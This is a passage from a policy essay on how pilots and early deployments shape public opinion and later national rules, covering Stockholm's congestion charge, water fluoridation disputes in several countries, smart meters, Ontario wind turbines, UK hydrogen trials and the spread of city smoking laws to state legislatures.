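Each survey drew a new sample, and the area surveyed changed. City residents were consistently about 3 points more favourable than the county overall, so the 12-point rise between April 2006 and December 2007 was probably closer to 9. This adjustment makes little difference to the longer trend, a doubling of support in six years.

### What the surveys rule out

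The most common explanation is that people saw traffic fall and realised the charge worked. To test this, Eliasson sorted respondents into 12 groups according to how much they stood to pay and how far they believed the charge reduced congestion. He then calculated how overall support would have changed if each group had kept its 2004 level of support and only the group sizes had changed.

If 40% of people believe the charge works, and 80% of them support it compared with 20% of everyone else, total support is 44%. If believers then grow to half the population and the rate of support within each group stays the same, total support rises to 50%. Any increase beyond that must come from people who like the charge more without having changed their view of what it does.

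In Stockholm, support for the congestion charge rose mainly because people with the same view of its benefits became more likely to support it. The share of people who saw benefits rose somewhat when the charge started, stayed level until 2007 while support kept rising, and by 2010–11 had fallen back to about its 2004 level, but support did not fall with it. Among people who saw "some benefits", support rose from a low of 35% to a high of 77%. Even among those who thought the charge had no effect at all on congestion, support more than tripled from its lowest point.

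Self-interest doesn't explain the change in opinion any better. People who paid more were less favourable at any given time, but support rose similarly in every group. Among those who paid often, it rose from 15% to 53%.

Fernandez and Rodrik's model explains why somebody had to impose the Stockholm trial much better than it explains what happened to opinion afterwards. The model predicts that support will rise among people who discover that they benefit, while those who lose remain opposed. Some frequent drivers may have discovered that the time they saved was worth more than the charge. But people knew before the trial whether they owned a car, and support among those without one fell and rose like everyone else's.

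People were also surprisingly unaware that their opinions had changed. The share intending to vote yes, this time counting the undecided, rose from 30% in 2005 to 49% in 2006. In the 2006 survey, 29% said they had become more positive that year. In the 2007 survey, only 13% said so in answer to the same question about 2006, too few to account even for the 19-point rise in intended yes votes.

People also underestimated how much their driving had changed. Their reports of their own trips implied a reduction of 5–10%, but private car trips across the cordon fell by about 30%, so people had not noticed roughly three-quarters of the reduction. A standard traffic model was much more accurate, predicting a 17% fall in peak-hour traffic when the actual fall was 19%.

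A government that only asks people after a pilot whether it changed their minds or habits will therefore miss much of what happened. It needs to survey them before the pilot starts. In Stockholm, that meant surveying them before the worst of the argument, because support had already dropped by 9 points between the first two surveys.

### What could have changed so many minds

There is still some evidence that people had underestimated the benefits. *Determinants of congestion pricing acceptability* (Hamilton, Eliasson and colleagues, 2014) cites a study in which Stockholm residents thought that congestion, parking problems and pollution had fallen more than they had expected, and that their own travel costs had risen less than they had feared. The meaning of the survey answers may also have changed, because a person who gets used to quiet streets may start to describe a large improvement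 as "some benefits".

People had also feared crowded trains, jams on the ring road and technical breakdowns, but these mostly didn't happen. This relief should have had the most effect on people who had to change their routine, so it can't easily explain why people who never crossed the cordon changed their minds as much as those who did.

Eliasson prefers to explain the change by how people understood the issue. Few people have an opinion on the efficient use of road space, so they judge a road charge by their views on a more familiar subject, such as taxes or the environment. The Greens had turned the charge into an environmental cause, which got it onto the agenda but also made it a moral dispute about cars. Before the trial, support fell most among car owners who would rarely have to pay. Eliasson suggests that the hostility to cars in the debate and the mayor's broken promise put them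 off.

The referendum and the infrastructure agreement then removed most of the controversy. Voters and every major party had now approved the charge, and spending the revenue on a motorway signalled that driving was acceptable. The timing fits this explanation quite well. Between April 2006 and December 2007, the charge's opponents adopted it and support rose considerably, even though beliefs about its effects did not change and no charge was in force for about a year of that period.

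However, none of the surveys measured how people framed the issue. Eliasson based his account on one city and developed it after the event, and he admits that parts of it are speculative.

Opinion may change simply because people accept whatever is already in place. Hamilton and colleagues describe an experiment by Schade and Baum in which people became more favourable to a road charge merely because they believed its introduction was certain. People also tend to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. Before a charge starts, they see the payment as a loss and the time saved as a gain. Once it is running, abolishing it would mean losing the time saved, so the same tendency favours keeping it.

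This would explain why opinion improved in every group, including people who thought the charge did nothing. The fall in support before the trial is harder to explain, because the government had already decided to go ahead and people should have been getting used to the idea. But voters could still reject the charge in the referendum after the trial, and support rose further once the vote settled the question.

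Laboratory experiments can test whether a trial changes opinion without the influence of politicians or newspapers. Cherry, Kallbekken and Kroll (2014) had participants vote on a tax that would increase the group's earnings, and found that a trial run reduced their opposition to it. But participants in such an experiment see the effect on their own earnings immediately, whereas drivers in Stockholm could not tell how much less they were driving.

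Politics and acceptance of the status quo probably changed opinion of Stockholm's congestion charge more than the discovery of benefits did, though the surveys can't separate these causes. Approval is some evidence that a policy works if people approve because they have seen it work, but people who approve of a policy because it is already in place might have come to approve of a worse one too. For a national government considering a mandate, traffic counts are therefore a better guide than a referendum to whether a charge works.

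Eliasson also asks whether it is ethical for experts to advise politicians to impose an unpopular policy on the grounds that voters will like it later. He gives no answer, but he worries that such reasoning could justify all sorts of paternalism.

### Charges that stayed unpopular

Edinburgh voters overwhelmingly rejected a congestion charge in a 2005 referendum, before anyone there had paid one. Hamilton and colleagues cite research which found that low expectations of the benefits were a main reason, and that drivers were more likely than others to vote no. Because the voters had no experience of the charge, the result is consistent with the experience effect. It also indicates how Stockholm might have voted if the opposition had got its referendum a year earlier.

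Hong Kong is a better test. Its government piloted electronic road pricing between 1983 and 1985, and the equipment worked well. But the pilot covered only a small fleet of vehicles and tested the billing without making drivers pay. Traffic did not fall, so residents got none of the benefits of a charge. They could see that the system was able to record where a car had been, and privacy became one of the main objections. The government dropped the scheme.

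Lyon's residents experienced a toll directly and hated it. In 1997 a private company opened a new section of ring road there, with a toll that was higher at busy times. The authorities altered access to parallel roads so that more drivers would have to use the new section, which took away free routes they were used to. People boycotted the road and demonstrated at the barriers every week, sometimes destroying them. The city eventually took over the road and cut the toll drastically.

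These cases suggest that the charge's benefits mattered in Stockholm, even though changing beliefs about them explain little of the shift in surveyed opinion. A charge that failed to reduce traffic would not have won over the newspapers, and the centre-right would have had much less reason to adopt it. Residents may have been responding to other people's reactions to the results rather than to the results themselves. If so, a pilot needs more than reliable equipment, because it has to work visibly enough to persuade journalists and politicians.

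Even a congestion charge that works may not win a majority, as happened in Gothenburg. The city introduced its charge in January 2013 against stronger opposition than in Stockholm. It also had much less congestion to remove, so residents had less improvement to notice. In an advisory referendum in September 2014, about 57% voted against keeping the charge, but the city kept it. Support may well have risen from its low starting point without passing half.

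In January 2025, New York began charging drivers to enter the busiest part of Manhattan, after failing to introduce a charge in the 2000s. Polls showed opposition falling over the first few months. But the federal government was trying to stop the charge at the same time, and some New Yorkers may have become less opposed to it for that reason.

### Whether opinion changes in other cities

Stockholm's successful trial of congestion charges does not seem to have raised support for them in Helsinki or Lyon. In the spring of 2011, five years after the trial, Hamilton and colleagues asked residents of all three cities much the same questions. Leaving out the undecided, 68% supported congestion charges in Stockholm, 36% in Helsinki and 32% in Lyon. Support in Helsinki and Lyon was close to what it had been in Stockholm just before the trial.

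The cities differ in other ways, so Hamilton and colleagues estimated how support varied with car ownership, expected payments, environmental concern, trust in government and other attitudes. They then calculated what support would have been if residents of all three cities had been identical in these respects. Stockholm's lead over Lyon shrank from 36 points to 28, and its lead over Helsinki from 33 to 21. The researchers interpret the remaining gaps as mainly an effect of experience.

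That is a reasonable guess, but the method can't confirm it. Of the three cities, only Stockholm had a congestion charge, so the remainder would also include the effect of anything else peculiar to Stockholm. People there considered abolishing an existing charge, while people in Helsinki and Lyon considered introducing one, so those who prefer the status quo would lean towards the charge in Stockholm and against it in the other two cities. The method could also understate the effect of experience. Living with a charge may have changed how much people expected to pay or how fair they thought pricing was, in which case removing those differences would remove part of that effect.

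Local debate also seems to affect what people consider when they judge a charge. In Helsinki, where a detailed plan to charge by the kilometre was under discussion, self-interest accounted for 54% of what the statistical model could explain. The figure was 29% in Stockholm and 20% in Lyon, where the question was hypothetical. Success elsewhere is unlikely to have much influence on someone who has just worked out what a local plan would cost them each month.

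Sceptics in other cities could also reasonably say that Stockholm was an easy place to start. Public transport already carried 60–65% of motorised trips to and from the centre, and 80% at rush hour, so most commuters had little to lose. Water around the city leaves few ways in, so 18 charging points were enough. The site selection problem therefore affects opinion as well as traffic. A city where most people drive to work would have more losers, and they would be harder to win over.

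Without earlier surveys from Helsinki and Lyon, we cannot rule out some change in opinion there. But any demonstration effect on the public was too small to raise support above about a third. Helsinki had dropped its plans by the time Hamilton and colleagues published their results.

Stockholm's example persuaded politicians in Gothenburg, who went ahead with a charge even though most of their voters had not been persuaded. The politicians had seen Stockholm use its charge to obtain a large amount of national money, and they negotiated a similar agreement in which Gothenburg's charge would cover almost half the cost and the national government would pay the rest.

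## How an early deployment can organise lasting opposition

The parties that opposed Stockholm's congestion charge later raised it, but other early deployments have left behind opponents who were still campaigning decades later. Entrenched resistance is opposition that has gained organisations, legal rights or fixed positions, and that outlasts the dispute that started it. A government that then proposes a national mandate faces opponents with lawyers, allies in other towns and some experience of winning.

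Resistance usually becomes entrenched in steps. An early deployment burdens or frightens an identifiable group of people whom nobody consulted. They organise, which is easier if they live close together or share a water supply. Their arguments spread to places that have not yet adopted the technology, where residents have heard about the risks but have not experienced the benefits. A concession or a court ruling then gives their position legal force, which lasts after most people have lost interest.

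The way a government carries out a policy can help the policy's opponents. *Self reinforcing and self undermining feedbacks in subnational climate policy implementation* (2020), a paper on climate policy in Ontario, describes how a policy's design can inadvertently give opponents many chances to present it as a loss.

### Endorsed before the trials had finished

Water fluoridation has produced the longest of these disputes. Fluoride reduces tooth decay, and everyone on a fluoridated supply drinks it. In 1945, health officials launched a trial in four cities, including Grand Rapids in Michigan and Newburgh in New York. They paired each with a similar city nearby whose water contained little fluoride and planned to compare them for 15 years, according to the *Timeline for Community Water Fluoridation* from the CDC, the American public health agency.

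Chadwick, Lamia and Zaro-Moore, who reviewed research on fluoridation disputes for the CDC, recount that Grand Rapids residents reported weight gain and skin rashes in early January 1945, before any fluoride had been added to their water. Delays had postponed fluoridation until 25 January.

The first results made other cities unwilling to wait for the trials to finish. By 1949, schoolchildren in Newburgh had 32% fewer cavities, and in June 1950 the US Public Health Service endorsed fluoridation (Kingston Creative, *Kingston, NY Helped Prove Fluoride Works. So Why Don’t We Use It?*). After six years as the comparison city for Grand Rapids, Muskegon demanded fluoride for its own residents, and the experiment lost one of its controls (American City & County, *Fluoride*).

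The later dental results supported the endorsement. CDC's *Achievements in Public Health, 1900-1999* reports that decay fell by 50–70% among children in the fluoridated cities over 13 to 15 years. Many children would have lost teeth if officials had waited for those figures, and officials could already draw on experience from towns with natural fluoride in the water. But they had planned to wait 15 years and decided after five, which probably allowed opponents to keep accusing them of haste even after the good results came in.

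### Why voters refused what councils accepted

The United States has no federal fluoridation mandate. States and local authorities decide whether to fluoridate water, according to the American Dental Association (2025), which campaigns for fluoridation. Opponents could therefore fight it one city at a time.

Between 1950 and 1967, American communities held 1,009 referendums on fluoridation and rejected it in 59% of them. Chadwick and colleagues found similar results for 1980 to 1988, when voters approved it in 36% of 150 referendums, while councils and other official bodies approved it in about three-quarters of their decisions. In the 2000 election cycle, councils and boards approved it in 10 of 11 votes, while the public rejected it in 14 of 23.

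These figures exaggerate the effect of holding a vote, because politicians tend to decide the easy cases themselves and leave the difficult ones to voters. Opponents sent letters and petitions, and nervous councillors responded by calling a referendum. They had little reason to call one in a city where nobody objected.

Crain, Katz and Rosenthal (1969) made a better comparison, relating fluoridation outcomes in more than 700 cities to the form of local government, which a city would normally have settled before anyone proposed fluoride. Martin (1989) summarises their findings in *The sociology of the fluoridation controversy*. Cities with party politics and little citizen input were the most likely to adopt fluoridation. Cities with nonpartisan government, which made it easier for citizens to take part, were more likely to hold a referendum and so to reject it. Stable blue-collar cities had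 the least difficulty with fluoridation and the most educated communities had the most, even though surveys of individuals had found more support among educated people.

Crain and Rosenthal's explanation has more to do with politicians than with voters. In middle-class cities, residents are easy to mobilise, party loyalty is weak and politicians are cautious, so a modest number of determined opponents can turn a technical decision into a public fight. A mayor backed by a strong party can safely ignore them. Open support from mayors and civic organisations also made fluoridation more likely to pass. Comparing cities by form of government is an imperfect test of this explanation, since those that chose nonpartisan government also differed in other ways, including their social class.

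Voters also changed their minds during campaigns. Polls taken before any public debate often showed large majorities for fluoridation, but the referendums that followed often rejected it by large majorities. One explanation is that voters heard from two sets of apparent experts, could not tell which to trust, and chose to leave the water as it was. They voted before experiencing fluoridation, whereas people in Stockholm voted after living with the charge for seven months.

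Martin complains that most of this research assumed fluoridation was beneficial and treated opposition as a malfunction. His complaint has some merit, because many opponents objected to the compulsion as much as to the fluoride.

### The same objection under three sets of laws

In Ireland, a 1960 law required health authorities to fluoridate water before any town had done so. Dublin's supply was fluoridated in 1964. Opponents had much the same objection as those elsewhere, but they were challenging an act of parliament. Gladys Ryan, a Dublin mother, argued in court that the law violated her family's constitutional rights. The courts accepted that the constitution protects bodily integrity but held that fluoridation did not infringe it, and the Supreme Court dismissed her appeal in 1964. Ireland still fluoridates its water.

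The Netherlands began with a trial in which the town of Tiel fluoridated its water in 1953, with nearby Culemborg as the unfluoridated comparison. Up to the age of 15, children in Tiel developed 60% less decay, according to Kalsbeek (1992). Edeler and Eijkman (2012), in *De drinkwaterfluoridering in Nederland, 1946-1976*, describe how the trial's leader and two senior health officials agreed in the 1950s not to publish the favourable results, even in professional journals. The press barely discussed the experiment until 1960.

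The government then licensed municipalities to fluoridate under an existing water supply law. In 1962 opponents asked for parliament to decide, and in 1963 the government's own public health council, which supported fluoridation, recommended a proper law. Ministers ignored both. By the late 1960s about 2.5 million people had fluoridated water, and action groups were taking their objections to the highest courts.

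In 1970 the Dutch Council of State, which advises the government and hears appeals against it, told ministers to give objectors access to unfluoridated water. In 1973 the Supreme Court ruled that the water supply law did not authorise fluoridation. The ruling did not depend on whether fluoride was safe or whether the trial in Tiel had worked. Tiel stopped fluoridating its water that December.

The health minister, Irene Vorrink, tried to close the gap with a bill she presented as a technical change. This annoyed members of parliament, who had been left out for more than a decade and now wanted to discuss the principle. A few weeks before the debate in 1976, a television programme broadcast an American researcher's claim, already refuted, that fluoridation had caused tens of thousands of cancer deaths. The bill was already in trouble, and the government withdrew it after the broadcast, which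 Edeler and Eijkman regard as the final blow.

After they had won, the opponents went on to campaign for a right to physical integrity, which entered the Dutch constitution in 1983. Edeler and Eijkman think it would make reviving fluoridation extremely difficult, though it does not forbid the practice outright. *Stopzetting van drinkwaterfluoridering* reports that 15-year-olds in Tiel had 18% more tooth decay in 1979–80 than 15-year-olds had in 1968–69, a real harm but one unlikely to provoke street protests.

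British officials made a similar legal mistake, partly because they were trying to act ethically. In *Legal mobilization and anti-fluoridation campaigning in post-war Britain*, Weston (2026) traces the mistake to the fluoridation pilots that began in 1955–56 in Kilmarnock, Anglesey, Watford and Andover. The government funded these under its health research powers. Opponents objected that nobody had consented to take part in an experiment, and some invoked the medical research rules drawn up after the Nuremberg trials.

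Officials began calling the pilots "demonstrations". The name was fairly accurate, since they considered the science settled, but it undermined the legal basis for the funding. The Attorney General advised that a demonstration was not research. He added that water suppliers had no power to add fluoride to water that was already wholesome, whatever the scheme was called.

Civil servants wanted a new law on water fluoridation, but for nearly thirty years no government would fight for one. Norwich and Darlington had already pulled out of the fluoridation pilots under public pressure, and legal action helped to halt or discourage schemes elsewhere. In 1983 a Scottish judge ruled that a plan to fluoridate Strathclyde's water was unlawful. Parliament changed the law two years later, which Weston considers rather too late. In 2022 about 10% of people in England drank artificially fluoridated water,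 and nobody in Scotland or Wales did.

Three countries are too few to prove that a clear law at the start explains the different outcomes. Ireland was also smaller and more centralised, and it acted before the distrust of authority that Edeler and Eijkman describe in the Netherlands of the late 1960s. But Dutch and British opponents both won in court over legal powers, which their governments could have made clear in law early on.

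### From city referendums to state bans

American opponents never won a ruling like the Dutch one. The American Dental Association says no court of last resort has found fluoridation unlawful. Decades of opposition also did not stop fluoridation from spreading. By the association's figures, the share of people on public water systems who received fluoridated water rose from 65% in 2000 to 72.3% in 2022.

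The opponents kept the ability to reopen the question. Portland, Oregon, had rejected fluoridation three times since 1956 before its council voted 5–0 for it in September 2012. High Country News' *Don't drink the water* describes how a local group filed papers for a referendum almost immediately. The following May, voters rejected the plan by 60% to 40% (Kost, 2013).

In 2025 opponents of fluoridation won at the state level. Utah became the first state to ban adding fluoride to public water, effective 7 May (MS NOW's *Scientists say fluoride in public water is good. Utah just banned it*). Florida's ban followed in July. By then Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-standing critic of fluoridation, was the federal health secretary.

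Opponents could also cite a 2024 federal review that linked fluoride levels at least double the American recommendation to lower IQ in children. Some dental experts questioned the review's methods, and a later study found that children with fluoride in their water at more usual levels did better on cognitive tests than children without it. Louisville Public Media's *Kentucky House committee approves another effort to make water fluoridation optional* (2026) reports both results.

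Personal choice remained at least as important to opponents as health. Clark (2025) reports that Grayling, Michigan, ended decades of fluoridation 15 months after receiving a federal award for doing it well. The city manager asked why the city was forcing it on residents. *From Evidence to Engagement* reports that 13 of the 14 opponents in a recent study objected to mass medication without consent. Residents of Darlington made much the same objection in a 1955 petition.

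Opponents have had mixed success since. Kentucky requires most water systems to fluoridate, but its House of Representatives voted 67–29 in February 2026 to make this optional (WKMS, *Kentucky bill to make water fluoridation optional yet again flows out*, 2026). A similar bill had died in the state Senate the year before. In October, the Texas comptroller announced a review of fluoridation (Rykowski, *Texas Comptroller to Review Fluoridation*, 2026). Terrell (2026) complains in *Bills to Remove Fluoride From Water Getting Watered Down*, published in December by the same conservative magazine, that well-organised dental and public health groups had diluted or killed bills to restrict the practice.

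Removing an established technology can also organise people. About 43% of Utah's residents lost fluoridated water, and a coalition there now teaches schoolchildren about dental care with the stated aim of getting the fluoride back. KPCW's *A year after Utah's fluoride ban, education and awareness are the biggest* (2026) quotes a dentist who expects the effect on teeth to become visible in five to seven years. Fluoride's supporters are therefore campaigning about a harm that nobody can see yet, as its opponents were in 1945.

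In a July 2025 poll by the CareQuest Institute, an oral health charity that supports fluoridation, most opponents of the practice still thought each community should decide for itself (CareQuest Institute's *New Poll*). A state ban takes that decision away from communities as completely as a state mandate does.

### Smart meters and the right to refuse

Smart electricity meters record consumption at short intervals and send the readings to the supplier. Pacific Gas and Electric, the main utility in northern and central California, chose the Bakersfield area for one of its first large installations. In the summer of 2009, customers there complained that their bills had jumped after they got a new meter. The state regulator hired a consultancy, the Structure Group, to investigate.

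The consultants tested more than 750 smart meters and reported in September 2010 that nearly all were accurate. They attributed the high bills mainly to a hot summer, increased electricity use and higher rates, and criticised the company for handling complaints badly. Customers had received new meters and larger bills at the same time, and for a year only the company billing them had told them the meters were fine.

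By the time of the report, the dispute had moved to coastal counties hundreds of kilometres away, and the main complaint had become the radio signals from the meters. Testing the meters' accuracy did not address worries about health or privacy. Several local governments in those counties tried to stop the installations.

In February 2012 the regulator allowed customers to keep a traditional meter for an initial fee of $75 and then $10 a month, with lower charges for poorer households. The regulator could offer this opt-out without agreeing that the meters were dangerous. It let the most determined opponents leave the programme while installation went ahead for everyone else. But it also made refusal a permanent legal option, and it did not satisfy people who thought opting out should be free.

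In the Netherlands, the fight over smart meters was about the national mandate itself, a bill that would have made accepting a meter compulsory and punished refusal with a fine or even prison. A legal study for the Dutch consumers' association concluded that frequent readings could reveal when people were at home and how they lived, in breach of the right to privacy. The Senate declined to pass the bill in April 2009. Privacy had also been one of the main objections to Hong Kong's road-pricing pilot, but the Dutch bill covered nearly every home in the country.

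The government introduced a revised bill that let households refuse the meter, or accept it with remote readings switched off. The Senate approved this version in 2011, and most households later accepted a smart meter. Weakening the mandate probably got more meters installed than insisting on the original would have.

### Wind turbines and the 2011 election in Ontario

These histories cannot show how much of the opposition the deployment itself caused. *Electoral Backlash against Climate Policy* (Stokes 2015) addresses this problem unusually well. In 2009, Ontario, Canada, passed a clean energy law that did not let communities reject wind turbines. Developers chose sites largely for their strong wind, which does not normally affect how people vote, so differences in voting near the turbines can more plausibly be attributed to the turbines themselves.

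Stokes used wind speed to separate the effect of the turbines from that of other local differences. The method, known as instrumental variables, rests on a simple ratio:

effect of a turbine = (extra change in vote in windy places) / (extra share of windy places with turbines)

In a hypothetical example, if the government's vote share fell by 1 percentage point more in windy places than in calm ones, and the share of places with turbines was 20 percentage points higher among the windy ones, the estimated effect would be a loss of 1 / 0.20 = 5 percentage points in places with a turbine. This works only if wind affects the vote solely through turbines. Windy places may also be more rural, so Stokes had to adjust for such differences. She also made separate estimates by following the same places from one election to the next.

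Stokes (2015) reports in *Governments who push popular climate policies can be punished* that the governing Liberals lost between 4 and 10 percent of their vote share where turbines were located. The effect reached about 3 km from the turbines. Voters punished the provincial government, which had made the policy, but not the federal Liberals. More than 50 local groups had formed against wind power, according to *Policy Feedback in Renewable Energy Implementation*, and many commentators blamed rural anger for the Liberals' loss of their majority in 2011.

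A large loss of votes near turbines need not mean a large loss across a province, because most voters live nowhere near one. But the opponents were concentrated in particular districts, where a few percent of the vote could decide a seat, while the people who benefited from cleaner power were spread thinly and had little reason to vote on it. In 2018 a new Conservative government repealed the 2009 law and gave municipalities back their say over turbines. Electricity prices had also become a major grievance by then, so the turbines were only part of the cause.

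Turbines do not always have this effect. In the United States, Democrats seem to have gained votes where developers built turbines. Local jobs, lease payments or tax revenue may help explain the difference.

### Hydrogen in Whitby and Redcar

To test whether hydrogen could replace natural gas in home heating, the British government planned to convert a "village" of up to about 2,000 properties. In 2022 it shortlisted Whitby, a part of Ellesmere Port in north-west England, and Redcar, on the north-east coast. Households in the chosen area could take hydrogen or switch to electric heating, but not keep natural gas.

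Residents of Whitby objected to being test subjects, questioned the safety and cost of hydrogen, and complained that the gas company had chosen them before asking them. In July 2023 the government dropped the Whitby trial, citing a lack of local support. There were also protests in Redcar, but when the government cancelled that trial in December 2023, it said the expected supply of hydrogen would not be available. Only Whitby is therefore clear evidence that residents can stop a pilot.

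The company made the switch compulsory for the whole area because an existing gas pipe cannot carry natural gas to one house and pure hydrogen to the next. In Fife, Scotland, another gas company avoided this problem by building a separate hydrogen network for about 300 homes and inviting people to join. This approach is much easier to defend, but it costs more per home and tests hydrogen only on volunteers.

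### Consent, exit, benefit and trust

| Case | Consent | Exit | Benefit people could see | Who measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluoridation | Council or public vote, or neither | Bottled or filtered water | Fewer cavities, years later | Health bodies that also promoted it |
| California smart meters | None | None at first, then a paid opt-out | Little on the first bills | The utility, then an outside consultancy |
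| Ontario wind | No local veto | Moving away | Mainly payments to some landowners | Developers and the province |
| Whitby hydrogen | Choice of two replacements for gas | Electric heating | Little, since homes already had heating | The gas company and government |

Imposing a technology without consent does not by itself create lasting opposition. Stockholm imposed its congestion charge on a hostile public, but drivers could see that the roads were emptier, and everyone knew a referendum was coming. People in Tiel had not been promised a vote on fluoridation, and they could not easily notice its benefit because prevented cavities are invisible.

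Letting people opt out makes the most difference when one person's refusal does not stop the technology from working for others. A household can keep its old electricity meter at a modest cost to the company. Supplying fluoride-free water to scattered objectors is much harder, and keeping one house in Whitby on natural gas would have required a second network. Governments should therefore expect more opposition to technologies that people share, however safe they are. Even a device in a private car can provoke opposition if people cannot avoid it, as Congress found with the seat-belt interlock, which kept a car from starting until its occupants had buckled up.

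Independent measurement seems to help only if it comes early. The California consultants answered the question raised in Bakersfield, but only after the campaign had moved on to other questions. The Dutch dental researchers had excellent results but lost much of the advantage by keeping quiet about them. An outside body that starts measuring before the first complaint can at least establish which problems already existed, which in Grand Rapids would have included the rashes.

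### Whether the pilot created the opposition or found it

Perhaps these opponents would have appeared anyway, and the pilots were useful because they revealed the opposition early and at little expense. People in Grand Rapids blamed fluoride before there was any in the water, and Norwich and Darlington withdrew without having added any. British officials expected the Housewives' League, a group that distrusted state controls, to object. If residents of a single suburb were going to stop hydrogen heating, the government was better off finding out before it converted millions of homes.

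Existing attitudes explain the initial objections better than they explain the opposition that followed. The opponents in Darlington used arguments that a small number of campaigners had compiled and spread from town to town, so their resistance was not independent of earlier schemes. Stokes's results are also hard to explain by an existing dislike of wind power, because the Liberals would then have lost about as many votes in similar places without turbines. However, her study measures votes, not how long the anger lasted. The Dutch case has the clearest evidence that opposition lasted, since the campaigners went on to seek a constitutional right after fluoridation had been defeated.

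Even a pilot that creates some opposition can be worthwhile, depending on how much would be lost if the national programme failed late. Suppose a national programme is worth 50 if it survives and loses 100 if opponents stop it halfway, with a 30% chance that they will. Starting nationally has an expected value of 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 100 = 5. A pilot that costs 5 and reveals fatal opposition in time to cancel avoids the loss of 100, which raises the expected value to 0.7 × 50 − 5 = 30. The pilot is still the better choice unless it creates enough opposition to raise the chance of failure from 30% to at least 80%.

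If stopping halfway loses only 20, starting nationally is worth 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 20 = 29. The pilot, worth 30, is barely better, and it becomes worse if it raises the chance of failure above 32%. A national hydrogen conversion is closer to the first case, because reversing it would mean changing the pipes and boilers again. Fluoridation is closer to the second, as in Grayling, which shut off its equipment less than two weeks after the council voted and sent back six unopened barrels.

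## How local rules lead to, or hold back, a national rule

American opponents of fluoridation fought it one city at a time for decades before two states banned it. Many other local disputes never reach a state legislature. A city's restrictions on smoking in restaurants may give state legislators a model to copy (the snowball effect), or they may satisfy the people who cared most about the smoke, so that those people stop pressing for a state law (the pressure-valve effect).

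Local rules can also lead to a national one because the firms that have to obey them may ask for a single, milder rule in place of many.

### City smoking laws and state legislatures

In *Bottom-Up Federalism*, Shipan and Volden (2006) looked for both effects in the smoking laws of all 50 American states between 1975 and 2000. In that period, 40 states restricted smoking in government buildings, 32 restricted it in restaurants, and 31 restricted the sale of cigarettes outside their original packs, which makes it harder for teenagers to buy them. About half of the 663 cities with more than 50,000 people also adopted their own smoking restrictions.

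The study uses event history analysis, the same method as Shipan and Volden's work on cities, but follows states. It measures local activity as the share of a state's population living in cities that already have such a law. On average, this share made no clear difference. Either local laws didn't matter to the states, or the two effects cancelled each other out.

To find out which, Shipan and Volden let the effect vary with a feature of state politics, P:

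effect of local coverage = b1 + b2 × P

A positive sum means a snowball effect, and a negative sum means a pressure-valve effect. The effect is on the logarithm of the odds of adoption, where the odds are the chance that the state adopts the law divided by the chance that it doesn't.

When P was an index of how professional the state legislature was, b1 was −4.54 and b2 was 14.03. Professional legislatures pay their members well, employ large staffs and have long sessions. The sum b1 + b2 × P is negative when P is below 0.32 and positive when it is above. The average state scored about 0.20, which gives −4.54 + 14.03 × 0.20 = −1.73. If city laws in that state spread to another 10% of the population, the odds of a state law would fall by about 16%. Michigan scored about 0.5, which gives +2.48, so the same spread would raise the odds there by about 28%.

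The pressure-valve effect was stronger in just over half of the states, those with the least professional legislatures. The two effects roughly balanced in about a third. The snowball effect was clearly stronger only in the remaining few, where legislators worked close to full time.

The effect of city laws on state restaurant smoking restrictions depended heavily on legislators' pay. A state that paid its legislators nothing had about a 4% chance of restricting smoking in restaurants in a given year if none of its cities had done so, and almost no chance once city laws covered half the population. With the same increase in city coverage, the chance rose from under 2% to over 16% if legislators earned $70,000, and stayed at 2.5% if they earned $35,000.

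Shipan and Volden suggest that part-time legislators with few staff are glad to treat a problem as solved once the cities have dealt with it. Full-time legislators have time to study what the cities did, and the ambitious ones want something to show voters outside their own districts. They can also respond better to restaurant owners who fear losing smokers to the next town, since a state law would apply the same rule to every town. Earlier research found that local laws in New York reassured policymakers there because restaurants stayed open and nobody went to jail for smoking.

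The strength of health lobbies seemed to matter in the same way. The formula gives −3.53 for states where health organisations were not among the 20 most influential lobbies (P = 0), −0.70 where they were in the top 20 (P = 1) and +2.13 where they were in the top 10 (P = 2). This result is much less certain. When Shipan and Volden analysed the three types of law separately, it held clearly only for cigarette sales. They also measured the lobbies' strength only once, in 1994, although the laws span 25 years.

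Many antismoking groups had focused on cities, where the tobacco industry resisted least. Judging by these results, that strategy would have worked well in a state such as Michigan but could have delayed a state law in most others. In those other states, campaigners also needed to lobby the state legislature before their supporters lost interest.

### From the states to Congress

Shipan and Volden studied cities and states, so applying their results to a national law is an inference. They expect local and state successes to spread upwards where active national interest groups build on them. Their results also suggest that Congress should favour a snowball effect, because its members work full-time and have large staffs.

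Yet Congress passed no national restriction on smoking in restaurants in those 25 years, although most states passed their own. One reason may be that the tobacco industry seemed stronger at higher levels of government. A professional legislature is better able to copy a local law, but a national industry also has the most reason to spend its money there.

National debate can slow state lawmaking. In the USC Bedrosian Center's *Are States the Little Engines that Could?*, McCann, Shipan and Volden report that congressional hearings and bills on smoking made states with less professional legislatures and weaker health lobbies less likely to pass their own laws. Those states may have been waiting for Congress to deal with the problem. A national bill that never passes can therefore leave a country with fewer local rules than if nobody had proposed it.

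### Why firms ask for a national rule

In 1985 Elliott, Ackerman and Millian argued that industry self-interest could explain America's first important air pollution laws, even without a well-meaning Congress. Car makers and soft coal producers faced state laws that were becoming stricter and differed from one another, so they sought uniform federal standards to override them. DeShazo and Freeman (2007), in *Timing and Form of Federal Regulation*, call this defensive preemption.

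They add that state laws also lead supporters of regulation to seek a federal law. Environmentalists who have won in a few states still want action in the rest, and states that have imposed costs on their own industries may want their neighbours to do the same. Congress is more likely to pass a law when both sides want one, though they will still disagree about how strict it should be.

Whether a firm supports a strict national rule depends largely on how much of its market is already under strict rules. Suppose a car maker sells 100 cars, strict emission equipment costs 5 per car, and keeping a second version in production costs 350 in total. If states with strict rules buy 10 of the cars, making two versions costs 10 × 5 + 350 = 400, while fitting the equipment to every car costs 500. The firm will make two versions and oppose a strict national rule, because the rule would cost it another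 100.

If the strict states buy 33 cars, making two versions costs 33 × 5 + 350 = 515, so the firm fits the equipment to every car. A strict national rule would now cost it nothing extra and would impose the same expense on rivals that sell only in the other states. The firm would still save the most under a weak national rule that overrode the strict state rules, because it could then drop the equipment. It has reason to support a strict rule when a weak one looks politically impossible, or when it has already spent most of the money and would save little by dropping the equipment.

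Regulated industries have often sought a weak federal programme to displace strong state ones. The American Prospect (2017) gives the example of the chemical industry, which has long pressed Congress to preempt state rules. Brookings, a research institute in Washington, described corporations after the 1990s as more afraid of state regulators and tax collectors than of a divided federal government. Technology companies are now making a similar request for one federal law instead of many state AI laws.

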